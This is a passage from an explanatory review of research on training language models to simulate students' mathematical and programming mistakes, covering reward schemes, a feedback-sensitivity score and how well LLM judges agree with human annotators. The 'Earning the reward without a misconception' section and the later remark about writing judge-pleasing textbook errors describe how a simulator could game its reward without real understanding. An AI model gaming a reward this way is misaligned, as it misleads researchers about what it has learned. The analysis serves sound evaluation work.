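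| *KASER* | The student's own errors | Thousands of programs, linked to individual students | Overlap of errors up from 0.115 to 0.157 in Java | Yes, for individuals and classes |
| *PS²* | Invented mistakes, mixed with a strong model | None for training, average scores for calibration | Finer control of ability and better difficulty predictions on Eedi | Yes, on question difficulty and the range of answers |

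The largest improvement is on the only measure in the table that nobody has compared with real students. Do and colleagues assume that a good student corrects the mistake after one relevant explanation of a few sentences, but many real students would still be confused. If real students' SFS were 0.2, a simulator trained to score 0.57 would be less realistic than one that scored 0.2.

A system can also get closer to students' errors without extra training. Jiang and colleagues tested one such system, which predicts a student's next response, on two collections of tutoring conversations. It reproduced errors of the same type, at the same step and with the same cause as the student's 1.8 to 5.1 times as often as the best prompted alternative. They did not compare it with *KASER* or the other trained simulators.

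### Earning the reward without a misconception

A student that refuses every correction gains nothing from Do and colleagues' reward, but subtler shortcuts are possible. Because the generic feedback is always the same sentence, a model could learn to keep its wrong answer whenever it sees that sentence and correct itself after anything else. If it did this perfectly, its SFS would be 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, even though it could not distinguish relevant explanations from irrelevant ones.

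After supervised training, both models scored above 0.5 on Malrule, which required them to correct themselves at least ten percentage points more often after targeted feedback than after misaligned feedback. They must therefore have learned more than the shortcut. Their scores on Eedi were low enough that the shortcut could in principle explain them, although Do and colleagues report that corrections after misaligned feedback fell there too.

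Even a perfect SFS wouldn't show that the simulated student holds a misconception. The model is given the problem, the wrong answer and the teacher's comment, so it can work out the correct answer, check whether the comment explains the mistake, and then either give the correct answer or keep the wrong one. A simulated Raphael trained this way might defend 351 convincingly against an irrelevant comment, then correctly answer 295 when asked to take 30 from 325.

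The GRPO reward also doesn't favour keeping the same mistake over making a new one. After "try again", a student who keeps 63 and one who switches to 53 both earn half a point. The demonstrations had excluded new wrong answers, though, and the KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from what it learned from them.

A better test would follow the feedback with several related problems. The student should keep making the same mistake after an irrelevant comment and stop after a successful explanation. Researchers could reward this pattern directly, since a program can calculate the answer Raphael's rule gives for any subtraction.

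Rewards can also affect behaviour that they weren't meant to change. Sun and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of human simulation, including students' mathematical mistakes. Ordinary GRPO raised its score for simulating the mistakes from 0.46 to 0.58, but its characters became worse at keeping secrets in simulated conversations where each had private goals. When a judge also gave written criticism during training and the model revised its replies, the characters kept secrets better, but the score for students' mistakes was slightly lower, at 0.56.

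### Can a language model judge a realistic mistake?

All of these reward schemes rely on language models as judges, except *SMART*'s preference pairs, which use grades from real tests. This is riskier when the judge has a harder decision to make. When Do and colleagues use GRPO, the judge only checks whether a student ended up with 57, which is easy. Deciding whether a student engaged with an explanation is harder, and for the demonstrations GPT-4o-mini made that decision about its own writing.

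Jiang and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's judgements against those of three human annotators, using 200 student messages for each type of judgement. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when two sets of labels match completely and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance.

| Judgement | Agreement among people | GPT-5.4 and the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, incorrect or neither | 0.84 | 0.83 |
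| Contains a mathematical error | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Type of knowledge involved | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Step where the error occurred | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Cause of the error | 0.66 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.4 judged errors nearly as well as people did, but both identified the cause of an error less reliably than its presence. A misconception is a cause, so a reward for reproducing one will be noisy even with a good judge. Training can amplify that noise if the simulator learns to write errors the judge easily recognises, such as neat textbook mistakes.

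*KASER* has a further risk because it uses the same coding model as both the simulator and the judge of errors during training. If the judge misses a kind of mistake, the simulator gets no reward for making it. A different model, o4-mini, does the final scoring, so the reported gains are less likely to come only from optimizing for the first judge. Duan and colleagues also had people label errors in programs for 50 problems. These human labels agreed somewhat less well with the language model's (an F1 score of 0.75) than with one another (0.81).

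None of these checks shows whether a simulated student reacts to teaching as a real one would. To find out, researchers could give real students targeted, misaligned and generic feedback on their own mistakes and record their next answers. Those answers would provide a human SFS to aim for and could replace the invented demonstrations.
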